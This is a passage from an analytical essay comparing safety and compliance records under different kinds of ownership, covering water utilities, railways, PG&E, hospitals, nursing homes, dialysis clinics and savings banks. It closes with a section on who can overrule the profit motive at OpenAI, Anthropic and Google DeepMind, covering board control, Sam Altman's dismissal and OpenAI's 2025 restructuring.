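Konisky and Teodoro argue that cities find it harder than companies to pay for obeying the law. New equipment costs both about the same, but a private utility can usually recover the money through a formal price review, while a city's managers must persuade politicians who fear voters' reaction to higher bills. They argue that a city also risks less by breaking the law, because regulators may sympathise with fellow public servants and public bodies often win when they appeal to courts or legislators. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, lost in court when it resisted environmental laws that blocked its Tellico Dam, but then obtained an exemption from Congress.

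Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year, and a company without one has a 30 per cent chance of a $4 million fine. The expected fine is $1.2 million, so the company buys the filter. A city's chance of a fine is a fifth lower, at 24 per cent, so its expected fine is $960,000. If the city's managers find winning support for higher bills as unpleasant as losing another $200,000, they treat the filter as if it cost $1.2 million and don't buy it.

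This explanation implies that fines should do little to improve public facilities. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* reports that Earnhart and Jacobson found the opposite for water pollution. They followed 728 private and 1,787 government-owned facilities in six states between 1997 and 2016. Government-owned facilities committed fewer violations after a regulator took action against them, while action against private facilities had no detectable effect.

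They also found that the 1,346 municipal sewage works exceeded their pollution limits more often than private facilities did, although the sewage works reported more diligently. Regulators also took action against the sewage works more often, which does not fit the idea that governments are lenient with one another. The other 441 government facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, exceeded their limits less often than private ones and received less attention from regulators.

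The sewage works' poor record may have little to do with their owners. A factory can change what it puts down the drain, but a sewage works has to treat whatever arrives, including stormwater. Konisky and Teodoro's comparison within industries is fairer in this respect. Earnhart and Jacobson's evidence on enforcement is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what happened at facilities after regulators acted. Perhaps a public penalty embarrasses elected officials, or helps a manager persuade the council to raise rates.

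If so, public bodies may violate the rules because money is hard to raise rather than because they are immune to punishment. Regulators could then improve their compliance by fining them as readily as they fine companies, or by helping them pay for equipment. Konisky himself warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*.

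### Water companies in England and Wales

British water companies have three kinds of owner. Investors own the nine companies that handle nearly all of England's sewage. Scottish Water belongs to the state. Welsh Water has had no shareholders since 2001, when the non-profit Glas Cymru bought it with borrowed money and promised to use any surplus for customers' benefit. Ofwat regulates prices in both England and Wales, so comparing Welsh Water with the English companies comes closer than most comparisons to isolating the effect of having shareholders.

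The table compares serious pollution incidents in 2024. The English figures come from the Environment Agency's *Pollution incident report* (2025) and the Welsh figure from Natural Resources Wales' *NRW strengthens regulation of water companies as annual performance reports published*. The rates use rounded figures for the number of people whose sewage each company handles.

| Company | Owner | Serious incidents | Per million people |
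|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Water | Investors | 15 | 3.2 |
| Yorkshire Water | Investors | 13 | 2.4 |
| Thames Water | Investors | 33 | 2.1 |
| Welsh Water | Non-profit | 6 | 1.9 |
| The other six English companies | Investors | 14 | 0.5 |

Welsh Water had six serious incidents and would have had about four at the average English rate, a difference that could easily be chance. Including minor incidents, it had 155 and the English companies had 2,801, according to BBC News' *Serious water pollution incidents up 60% in England, Environment Agency says*. Both figures are about 50 per million people. Wales has more miles of sewer per person than England, so an equal rate per person may reflect slightly well on Welsh Water.

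The English companies differ far more from one another than they do, on average, from Welsh Water. Two of them, Northumbrian and Wessex, had no serious pollution incidents in 2024 (The Water Report, *Two firms cause no serious pollutions in 2024*, 2025). Wessex and Southern both have shareholders, so having shareholders cannot explain the difference between their records.

Welsh Water has no shareholders to pay, but it caused nine serious incidents in 2025, its highest number on record, according to Peters (2026), in *The burst sewage main near Kenfig*. Four came from a single sewage main, which runs through a nature reserve. The company kept the main in use for more than two years after it started bursting in August 2023, and is now replacing it at a cost of £30 million. In June 2026 Ofwat concluded that Welsh Water had failed to operate, maintain and upgrade its sewage works and pipes adequately,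 and secured a £44.7 million package from it, according to Betteley (2026), in *Can Welsh Water finally stop 'unacceptable' sewage spills?*. Ofwat had already reached similar findings against several English companies.

Regulators also give each company up to four stars for its environmental record. Welsh Water got two for 2025. Four English companies (Southern, Thames, South West and Yorkshire) got one star, according to Defra's *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution* (2026). Four more got two stars, according to the Environment Agency's *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026), and one got four. Welsh Water's rating is therefore in the middle of the English range.

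Hafren Dyfrdwy, a small company serving part of the Welsh border, has the same environmental regulator as Welsh Water and belongs to the listed company Severn Trent, but it is too small for its safety record to tell us much. It had caused no serious incidents since its creation in 2018, according to Natural Resources Wales' *NRW steps up regulatory action*. Its *Pollution Incident Reduction Plan 2026* (2026) puts it at only 2.4 per cent of the size of South West Water, and at Welsh Water's 2024 rate, a company that small would have a serious incident about once every twelve years. Hafren Dyfrdwy also agreed in October 2026 to pay £280,000 over failures that led to sewage spills, according to Williams (2026), in *Welsh water firm to pay £280,000 after sewage spill failures*.

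### Who is counting the spills

These figures depend on how thoroughly people look for pollution. Welsh Water itself reported only 74 per cent of its known incidents, and regulators learned of the rest from others. The best companies reported 88 to 92 per cent, according to *Welsh Water recorded its worst ever result for serious pollution incidents* (2026). Because Welsh Water missed about a quarter of its known incidents, it probably also missed some that nobody else noticed.

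English regulators are inspecting water companies much more often than before. The Environment Agency's *Our response to media coverage on incident attendance* (2025) reports more than 4,600 inspections in 2024–25 and plans for 11,500 in 2026–27. English companies may therefore appear to get worse as inspectors find more problems.

Storm overflows, the outlets that release diluted sewage when rain fills the sewers, discharged about six times as often per person in Wales as in England in 2025. The campaign group Surfers Against Sewage counted 101,176 discharges in Wales (Mansfield, 2026, *More than 100,000 sewage discharges recorded in Welsh waters*). England had fewer than 300,000, after a fall of 35 per cent in one year (Environment Agency, *Fewer and shorter storm overflow spills in 2025, new monitoring data shows*). But Wales is much wetter, so it would be rash to attribute the difference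 to ownership.

Scottish Water is the hardest of the three to judge. The regulators' first joint report, *Water industry performance insights* (2026), covers only England and Wales, and Scotland classifies incidents differently. Every English overflow now has a monitor, while Scottish Water monitored only a small minority of its overflows until it began installing about 1,000 more monitors in the early 2020s. A low count of Scottish spills could therefore reflect a lack of monitors. Official surveys rate about two-thirds of Scotland's waters as good or better, compared with roughly a sixth of England's, but Scotland also has about a sixth of England's population density and far less intensive farming.

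### Who pays for new sewers

Critics of privatisation say that water companies have paid dividends with money they should have spent on pipes. Supporters of public ownership often quote an estimate that Scottish Water has invested about a third more per household than the English companies since 2002. This is some evidence for their view, though Scotland is also thinly populated and so needs more pipe per household.

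Welsh Water's history suggests that removing dividends is not enough to produce high investment. According to Natural Resources Wales' *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025*, the latest price review secured £1.7 billion for environmental improvements in Wales up to 2030, almost six times as much as in earlier five-year periods. Welsh Water had already operated without shareholders for over twenty years. The extra money came when regulators approved it and let customers' bills rise.

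Investor-owned companies depend on the same decision. Ofwat has allowed the companies in England and Wales to spend £104 billion between 2025 and 2030. That sum includes running costs, so we can't compare it with the Welsh £1.7 billion. Between 2020 and 2025, almost all of the companies spent more than their total allowances rather than keeping part of the money as profit, according to Ofwat's *Water Company Performance Report 2024-25*. Some of that overspending may reflect inefficiency or rising prices instead of extra care.

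The current reforms leave ownership largely unchanged. In November 2026 MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee asked for better inspection, checks on the data that companies supply, and a real threat of special administration, in which a court-appointed administrator takes over a failing company (*Reforming the water sector*, 2026). The government already blocks bonuses for chief executives after the worst incidents, and Defra expects this to affect six of them for 2025. Konisky and Teodoro's argument suggests that this penalty has an advantage, because a manager feels the loss of a bonus even at a company with no shareholders to bear a fine.

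### Railtrack and Network Rail

Britain replaced an investor-owned railway company after a fatal accident. The government had sold Railtrack, which owned the track and signals, to investors in 1996. On 17 October 2000 a cracked rail shattered under an express train at Hatfield, north of London, and four passengers died. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor had known about the cracks for months, and the replacement rail was already lying beside the line.

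Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same condition, so it imposed emergency speed limits at more than a thousand places. The repairs and the compensation it owed to train companies wrecked its finances. The government put it into administration in October 2001, and a year later Network Rail took over the tracks. Network Rail had no shareholders and paid no dividends, and the government guaranteed its debts. Since 2014 official statisticians have classed it as part of the public sector.

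The state-owned British Rail also had serious accidents, which weakens Hatfield as evidence that shareholder ownership makes track less safe. In 1988 a wiring fault at Clapham Junction in London caused a collision that killed 35 people. The technician responsible had taken one day off in the previous thirteen weeks.

In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007), Andrew Evans, a transport safety statistician, projected the trend in accidents under British Rail forward and compared it with the whole accident record after privatisation. He found no evidence that the railway had become more dangerous. Accidents had kept getting rarer, at least as fast as before. Railtrack did neglect its rails, but this did not outweigh the improvements elsewhere on the network.

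The record since the change of owner is good. In February 2007 a train derailed on badly maintained points at Grayrigg in Cumbria, killing one passenger. No other passenger died in a train accident on the main-line network until August 2020, when a train hit debris washed out of a faulty drain at Carmont in Scotland. Both accidents involved poor work on infrastructure that Network Rail was responsible for.

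It would be wrong to credit this improvement to the lack of dividends. By the end of 2003 the railway had fitted equipment that automatically brakes many trains approaching a red signal too fast, a project that began under Railtrack. Trains were also becoming safer in many countries. In *Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* (2011), Evans estimated that fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by about 6 per cent a year between 1990 and 2009, a pace that halves the rate in about eleven years.

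In 2003 Network Rail also decided to take maintenance back from private contractors and employ the staff itself. Hart and colleagues' argument about contracts suggests that this would help, but an investor-owned company could have made the same decision. Although the case shows that a country can remove shareholders from a dangerous network without making it less safe, it doesn't show that removing them made the network safer.

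### PG&E and the customers who did not take over

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an investor-owned utility, supplies about 16 million people in northern and central California. In November 2018 a worn hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower that was almost a century old, and a live cable came loose. This started a fire that killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

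California's courts hold a utility strictly liable for property that its equipment burns. PG&E expected claims from the Paradise fire and earlier fires to exceed $30 billion, more than its shares had been worth just before the Paradise fire, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Strict liability had not been enough to make PG&E replace the hook. This is what the judgment-proof model predicts, though PG&E's managers may also have underestimated the danger.

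Later that year Sam Liccardo, the mayor of San José, proposed turning PG&E into a cooperative owned by its customers, and more than twenty other local leaders supported the idea. They argued that a cooperative could borrow more cheaply and spend on the grid what PG&E paid in dividends. The state accepted a rival plan from the company and its investors, after adding conditions on safety and management. PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020 with shareholders still in charge. But the legislature provided for a non-profit called Golden State Energy to take over if PG&E failed so badly that it lost its licence.

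The conversion never happened, so it provides no evidence of how safely a cooperative would have run the lines. PG&E's later record doesn't show whether a cooperative would have done better, either. PG&E's equipment started the Dixie Fire in 2021, which burned nearly a million acres. The company then reset many lines to cut the power within a fraction of a second when something touches them, and reported far fewer fires on those lines. A cooperative might have done this sooner, or it might have hesitated because the outages would have affected its owners.

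Publicly owned lines start fires as well. In October 2019 a branch blew onto a line owned by the city of Los Angeles and started the Getty Fire, which destroyed ten homes. A raw count of fires would favor most city utilities, because few of them run long lines through dry forest. A fair test would compare fires per mile of line in similar terrain and adjust for wind.

Customer ownership would also have divided control among millions of people. Paradise had about 26,000 residents before the fire, or one in every 600 people PG&E served. Most of the votes in a cooperative would have belonged to people in and around cities such as San José, who would have paid for safer lines in the hills through their own bills. They would have had a financial reason to do so, since $30 billion of claims comes to roughly $5,500 for each of about 5.5 million electricity accounts. But they would have been paying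 for tree-cutting every year to prevent the kind of fire that happens only occasionally.

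## What do hospitals, nursing homes and savings banks show?

PG&E's customers never took over the company, but many American hospitals, nursing homes and savings banks have no shareholders, and some have changed from one kind of owner to another. These industries allow much larger comparisons than nuclear power does. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025), for example, uses data on 3,209 non-profit and 1,082 for-profit hospitals.

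In health care, the people at risk are customers, though they often cannot judge the quality of their treatment. Savings banks are a closer match for industries that can harm outsiders, because when a bank fails, much of the loss can fall on an insurer and on taxpayers who never dealt with it.

### Death rates in hospitals

In 2002 Devereaux and colleagues combined 14 studies comparing death rates at American for-profit and non-profit hospitals. Patients at for-profit hospitals were 2 per cent more likely to die (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.8 per cent), according to *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of research on health-care ownership. If 50 of every 1,000 patients die at a non-profit hospital, about 51 would die at a for-profit one. A separate study of deaths around birth, covering 1.6 million patients, found a larger gap of 9.5 per cent.

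A gap of 2 per cent could easily come from differences between patients that the studies failed to measure. *Hospital ownership and quality of care* (Eggleston, Shen and colleagues, 2008) examined 31 studies to find out why their results disagreed. Whether for-profit hospitals looked worse depended on the region, the period and the source of the data. The combined estimate also changed with the choice of studies, many of which had analysed overlapping groups of hospitals. The effect of ownership may really vary from place to place, in which case a single national average is not very informative.

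More recent data show a larger gap. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026) compared 143 for-profit and 798 non-profit hospitals in ten states. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the 30-day death rate at for-profit hospitals was 0.48 percentage points higher for surgical patients and 1.13 points higher for medical patients. Across both groups, that is about 0.9 points, or a tenth of the non-profits' death rate.

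They attribute 40 to 45 per cent of the gap to nurse staffing. At for-profit hospitals, 71 per cent of nurses said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 per cent at non-profits. The for-profit hospitals had an average operating margin of 6.9 per cent while the non-profits were losing money, so lack of money does not explain the difference in staffing. But the staffing measure consists of nurses' opinions, from an average of fewer than nine nurses per for-profit hospital. Nurses at a badly run hospital may also complain about staffing even when the real problem is something else.

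*Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, another recent study, seems to contradict these results. It found that 6.26 per cent of heart-attack patients in for-profit hospitals died there, compared with 6.53 per cent in non-profits, but that for-profit hospitals had more patients return within 30 days of going home. McHugh and colleagues' measure is better because counting only deaths in hospital misses patients who die after they leave.

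### Hospitals that became for-profit

Comparing a hospital with itself before and after it changes ownership type avoids many of these problems. Joynt, Orav and Jha studied 237 hospitals that became for-profit and 631 similar hospitals that did not, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). The converted hospitals' finances improved, but their death rates and quality of care did not change relative to the others. The researchers also found no sign that nurse staffing got worse, or that new investment improved care, as for-profit companies often promise it will (Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*). Jha told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that ownership is "a distraction" for anyone who wants to improve hospital care.

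Studies of conversions in the 1990s had generally found that both profits and deaths rose, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?*. Hospitals now have to report more about their quality, which may have made it harder for new owners to cut corners. The hospitals that converted later may also have been run much like businesses already. And 237 hospitals may be too few to detect a difference as small as the 2 per cent that Devereaux and colleagues found.

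### Private-equity owners

Private-equity firms owned less than 1 per cent of American skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9 per cent by 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). Gupta, Howell and colleagues estimate in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* that private-equity ownership raised residents' death rate by 11 per cent. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell.

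Nursing homes admitted lower-risk patients after private-equity firms bought them, so a simple comparison would hide some of the harm. In *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), Gupta and colleagues therefore used the distance between patients and nursing homes as an instrument. People tend to choose a home nearby, and living near a private-equity home should not by itself make anyone healthier. The method measures the effect on patients whose choice depends on distance, and they may not be typical.

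The data cover more than 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, according to the Better Care Playbook, so the study compares private-equity firms with other for-profit owners. It therefore provides little evidence on whether non-profits are safer.

In *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) made a similar comparison for 51 hospitals that private-equity firms bought. They matched each one with up to eight hospitals of the same ownership type that had no private-equity owner. Infections, falls and other harms that patients suffered in hospital rose by 25 per cent, or 4.6 cases per 10,000 stays, relative to the matched hospitals. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, rose by 38 per cent even though the hospitals inserted 16 per cent fewer lines.

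Deaths in these hospitals fell slightly after the purchases, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after patients left. The hospitals were admitting slightly younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, so some deaths may have occurred after transfer.

In a study published in September 2025, Kannan and colleagues found that emergency-department deaths rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, from 52, after private equity firms acquired hospitals. The hospitals had cut spending on emergency-department salaries by 18 per cent relative to other hospitals (Miller, *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*), which is a plausible cause of the increase. But they had also cut salaries in intensive care by 16 per cent, and deaths there did not clearly change (Fierce Healthcare, *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition,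 study finds*).

Other evidence is more favourable to private equity. Cerullo, Yang and colleagues studied 257 hospitals in *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (2022). They found that the 30-day death rate for heart attacks fell by 1.4 percentage points after a private-equity purchase, relative to other hospitals. Death rates for four other conditions, including stroke and pneumonia, did not change. More than half of the hospitals belonged to HCA, a company that private-equity firms bought in 2006. Without HCA, the fall in the heart-attack death rate was nearly as large but could have been due to chance. Kannan and colleagues left HCA out of their study because the purchase came before their Medicare data began.

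*Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found that private-equity purchases of primary-care practices had no meaningful effect on how often patients went into hospital. The danger may be greatest where patients depend on enough bedside staff. This could also explain why private-equity owners made listed companies' workplaces safer but nursing homes more dangerous. A factory can cut jobs and become safer if it reorganises the work, but a nursing home still needs enough staff to help frail residents out of bed.

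### Non-profit nursing homes

Some nursing homes in the United States and Sweden got worse on certain measures of quality after they became for-profit, according to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*. Homes that became non-profit generally improved, but they had started to improve before the change, so the change may not have been the cause.

Two American studies used distance to the nearest non-profit nursing home the way Gupta and colleagues used distance to private-equity homes. One of them, Grabowski and colleagues (2013), found that short-stay patients at non-profit homes returned to hospital less often and regained more mobility. This is some of the better evidence that non-profit homes provide better care, because it does not depend on comparing homes that chose to convert.

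Nursing homes during the Covid-19 pandemic are a counterexample. Melo's *Understanding Nonprofit and Government Ownership* used mobile-phone location data to measure how strictly American nursing homes isolated their residents. Non-profit and government homes were stricter than for-profit homes. They had fewer deaths from Covid-19 but more from other causes, and more in total. Melo attributes the extra deaths from other causes to isolation worsening conditions such as dementia.

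The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, presents this as evidence that the profit motive improved care. For-profit homes needed to please residents and their families, who may have wanted visits more than protection. But homes with frailer residents may have had both stricter isolation and more deaths, and the study groups non-profits with government homes. Even so, the study illustrates a general problem with cautious owners, who may focus on the danger that regulators and newspapers are watching and increase another.

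### Chains and dialysis clinics

Dialysis clinics clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Devereaux and colleagues' second meta-analysis in 2002 combined eight studies and found that patients at for-profit clinics were 9 per cent more likely to die. Later work is less clear. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* found similar death rates at both kinds of clinic between 1998 and 2003. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* found that patients at for-profit clinics went into hospital slightly more often, but found no gap once it adjusted for whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis.

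*How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2018) followed about 1,200 independent dialysis clinics that large chains bought. The new owners replaced skilled nurses with less-skilled technicians, gave patients more of the drugs that earned the clinics the most, and put fewer patients on the waiting list for a kidney transplant. *Mergers and the Transference of Corporate Strategy* (2018), an early version of the study, reported a 73 per cent increase in doses of the anaemia drug Epogen. Patients' health and survival got worse after the takeovers, according to ScienceBlog.

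Each of these changes made financial sense. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, paid clinics for every unit of Epogen, and a patient who receives a new kidney no longer needs dialysis. In 2011 Medicare switched to a single payment for both the treatment and the drug, so extra doses became a cost to the clinic. A payer that knows which incentive is causing harm can therefore remove it without a change of ownership.

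The takeovers are closer to a comparison of small local owners with large distant ones than to a test of profit, because independent clinics can seek profit too. Microeconomic Insights' *How acquisitions affect firm behavior and performance* attributes the decline in care to how the chains ran clinics, not to weaker competition. Large fleets seem to have helped nuclear operators by spreading good practices, but a chain can spread harmful ones just as efficiently.

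### Who supervises a non-profit hospital?

Lewellen and colleagues found that non-profit hospitals' boards are poorly equipped to supervise managers. They compared 21 large non-profit hospital systems with 14 listed ones. The non-profit boards averaged 19.8 members, against 9.0 at the listed systems, and the non-profits' independent directors had less experience of health care and finance. These directors are usually unpaid, while a typical independent director of a listed system earns $270,000 a year and owns $594,000 of its shares.

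Chief executives' pay at non-profit hospitals rose with the hospital's profits but was unrelated to the quality of care or the amount of charity care. A ban on paying out profits therefore does not stop a board from rewarding managers for making a profit.

Takeovers also put less pressure on non-profit managers. Each year 4.8 per cent of for-profit hospitals joined a new hospital system, and the rate for similar non-profits was 2 percentage points lower. Among hospitals in poor financial health, non-profits were half as likely as for-profits to change hands. Bad care did not make non-profits more likely to be taken over.

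State attorneys general are supposed to protect the public's interest in non-profits, but more than half of their offices have fewer than four people to oversee every non-profit in the state. Lewellen and colleagues estimate that strict state approval rules account for more than half of the gap in takeovers. The rules also led some struggling hospitals to close.

These findings support Glaeser's view that non-profit managers answer to hardly anyone. But non-profit hospitals provided better care on average than for-profit ones. On an index of survival, readmissions and patients' recommendations, where the average hospital scores about zero, non-profits scored 0.08 and for-profits −0.29. Poor supervision may keep non-profits from being as good as they could be without making them worse than their competitors.

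### Savings banks and other people's money

Savers with deposit insurance get their money back if their bank fails, so they have little reason to ask how carefully it lends. The insurer repays them from premiums collected from other banks, and taxpayers may have to pay if that money runs out. The failed bank's shareholders, like the owner of a reactor who can't pay for the harm an accident causes, can lose only what they have invested.

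Suppose a savings bank has $4 million of its own capital and $96 million of insured deposits. It can make a batch of loans that is equally likely to earn $10 million or lose $14 million. The loans lose $2 million on average, but the shareholders gain $3 million on average, because they would either gain $10 million or lose only their $4 million. The insurer would cover the other $10 million of any loss, at an average cost of $5 million. If the bank had $14 million of capital, its shareholders would bear the whole loss, so they would refuse the loans.

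The managers of a mutual savings bank have no shares that would rise in value if risky loans paid off, and they would probably lose their jobs if the bank failed. The depositors get their insured money back either way, so neither group has much to gain from such loans.

Savings institutions in the United States, known as thrifts, lost heavily in the early 1980s when they had to pay savers more interest than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages. The government then let thrifts make riskier loans and hold less capital. Many lent to property developers in oil-producing states and failed after the oil price collapsed in 1986. The insurer of their deposits also became insolvent. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

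*Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) compared thrifts owned by shareholders with mutual thrifts between 1982 and 1988. The shareholder-owned thrifts had more variable profits. Mutual thrifts that converted to shareholder ownership bought riskier assets afterward, and their profits became more variable.

Esty's *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997) also follows two thrifts that were similar until 1983. One converted to shareholder ownership and only afterwards adopted a riskier strategy. It eventually failed and left others with the losses, after it had made large payments to its controlling shareholders.

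Conversion may not have caused all of the extra risk. Managers who already wanted to grow quickly had a reason to convert, because a mutual cannot sell shares. Regulators also encouraged weak thrifts to convert to bring in new capital, and a thrift close to failure has little to lose by taking large risks.

A 1989 policy change helps to separate these explanations. Until then, the insurer could give a failed thrift money and let it keep operating. From February 1989 the government closed or sold failed thrifts instead, so shareholders could expect to lose everything. Sharma, in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard*, found that shareholder-owned thrifts moved money into safer assets after the change, while mutuals barely changed their holdings. Sharma estimates that without the new policy the shareholder-owned thrifts would have held $4.5 billion less in securities, which are relatively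 safe, and lent $2.14 billion more.

The thrifts had the same owners before and after the policy changed, so the shift suggests that shareholders had been taking risks because they expected help. But the government tightened other rules in the same year, which may have affected shareholder-owned thrifts more because those thrifts held riskier loans. The shift was also incomplete, since shareholder-owned thrifts slightly increased their construction lending.

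### The housing crash

The same pattern appeared twenty years later. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) covers 1,160 thrifts with less than $10 billion in assets, of which 743 were mutuals. Mutual and shareholder-owned thrifts were subject to the same rules, but 2.3 per cent of the mutuals failed between 2007 and 2013, compared with 11.5 per cent of the shareholder-owned thrifts.

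Some of this gap reflects differences in location, capital and types of loan. After adjusting for these, Balla and colleagues estimate that a typical thrift's chance of failure would rise from 2.5 to 4.4 per cent if every thrift had shareholders. This probably understates the effect, because they adjust for lending to developers, which was itself a risk that owners chose to take. Among thrifts under the main federal regulator, 55 shareholder-owned ones and only three mutuals had more than a fifth of their assets in such loans. Of the 55, 16 failed.

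Mutuals also grew more slowly during the boom, so they had a lower activity level as well as safer loans. Newhouse's theory of growth-seeking non-profit hospitals would suggest the opposite. Mutuals may have grown more slowly partly because they had to finance growth mainly out of their own profits.

Some tests do not support the conclusion. The difference in one of the four risk measures disappeared after Balla and colleagues accounted for thrifts that had closed or merged before 2006. Among thrifts under the main federal regulator, the adjusted difference in failures could have been due to chance.

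A mutual can raise money from outside investors while its depositors keep control. In 2006, 67 mutuals had sold a minority of their shares through holding companies that the depositors still controlled. Only one of them failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that a bank can have some profit-seeking investors and stay cautious, as long as those investors don't control it.

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, are a counterexample. They had no ordinary shareholders, spent part of their profits on local causes and had regional politicians, depositors and staff on their boards. They also lent heavily to property developers. Of 45 cajas before the crisis, only two small ones survived in their old form, and Bankia, formed from seven of them, needed about €22 billion of public money. *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) found that cajas did worse when their chairmen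 had no banking experience or were political appointees.

Spain's cajas were non-profit and locally rooted, yet the rest of the country shared the losses from their bad loans. Lending to a housing developer brought jobs to the region immediately, which pleased politicians there. American mutuals had no such politicians to please, and their managers mainly had their own jobs to protect.

### How large are the differences?

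| What changes or differs | Outcome | Size of the difference | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit instead of non-profit hospital | Deaths | 2% more | Devereaux and colleagues |
| The same, ten states in 2024 | Deaths within 30 days | About 10% more | McHugh and colleagues |
| For-profit instead of non-profit dialysis clinic | Deaths | 9% more | Devereaux and colleagues |
| Hospital becomes for-profit | Deaths | No detectable change | Joynt and colleagues |
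| Private-equity firm owns nursing home | Deaths | 11% more | Gupta and colleagues |
| Private-equity firm buys hospital | Infections, falls and similar harms | 25% more | Kannan and colleagues |
| The same, mostly HCA | Heart-attack deaths within 30 days | 1.4 points fewer | Cerullo and colleagues |
| Chain buys dialysis clinic | Doses of Epogen | 73% higher | Eliason and colleagues |
| Shareholder-owned instead of mutual thrift | Failures, 2007–13 | Five times as many | Balla and colleagues |

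The percentages describe different kinds of harm, so a higher one does not necessarily mean a worse owner. But in health care, profit-seeking owners differ from one another at least as much as for-profit owners differ from non-profit ones. A hospital's patients may be at greater risk from a new owner that cuts staff quickly than from the hospital having shareholders.

The gap between thrifts is much larger, as the theory of external harm predicts when owners keep the gains and others cover the losses. However, bank managers can avoid most of the danger by turning down risky loans, which takes little effort and does them no personal harm. A cautious manager who wants a quiet life is therefore good for a bank's insurer but might be bad for a reactor's neighbours, because keeping a reactor safe means finding faults, arguing for money and stopping work to make repairs.

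## Who can overrule the profit motive at the leading AI companies?

An AI company can avoid some dangers by not releasing a model, much as a bank can turn down a risky loan. Refusing costs money in both cases, so it matters who has the right to refuse and how much that person would lose by refusing. OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and Google DeepMind all say they want to build AI that benefits humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares their legal structures, which differ much more than their missions do.

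### OpenAI as a non-profit with investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory funded by donors, including Elon Musk. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, and a non-profit cannot sell shares. In 2019 OpenAI therefore set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit.

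OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 without getting a vote on the board. But a cap on returns of 100 times the original investment affects an investor only if the company is extremely successful. Below the cap, investors gained from growth just as ordinary shareholders do.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

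On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The dismissal is the only time a non-profit board has openly used its power against the head of a leading AI company.

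OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the staff stay. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Even the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it. If they had all left, the board would have been running a company with hardly any staff. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its models, so employees could expect to do much the same work there.

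Employees also had money at stake. Many held rights to a share of future profits, and investors were about to buy some of these rights at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. That sale was unlikely to go ahead if Altman stayed away and the staff left. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's brief explanation mattered too, so we can't tell how many people signed for financial reasons. Altman held no direct stake in the company at the time, but he had the backing of people with a financial interest in it.

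According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The episode therefore shows how hard it is to remove a popular chief executive, but not whether the board could have delayed a dangerous model. A delay might have met less resistance, because employees would have kept their jobs and their leader.

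### The 2025 restructuring

Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed a plan under which the non-profit would mainly give out grants. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can go to court to protect charitable assets.

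The final deal, completed in October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and removed the limits on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation controls the company through special Class N stock, which lets it appoint and remove directors, rather than through its 26 per cent stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Bracy belongs to a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring and wants the company to tell investors more about this arrangement before it sells shares to the public.

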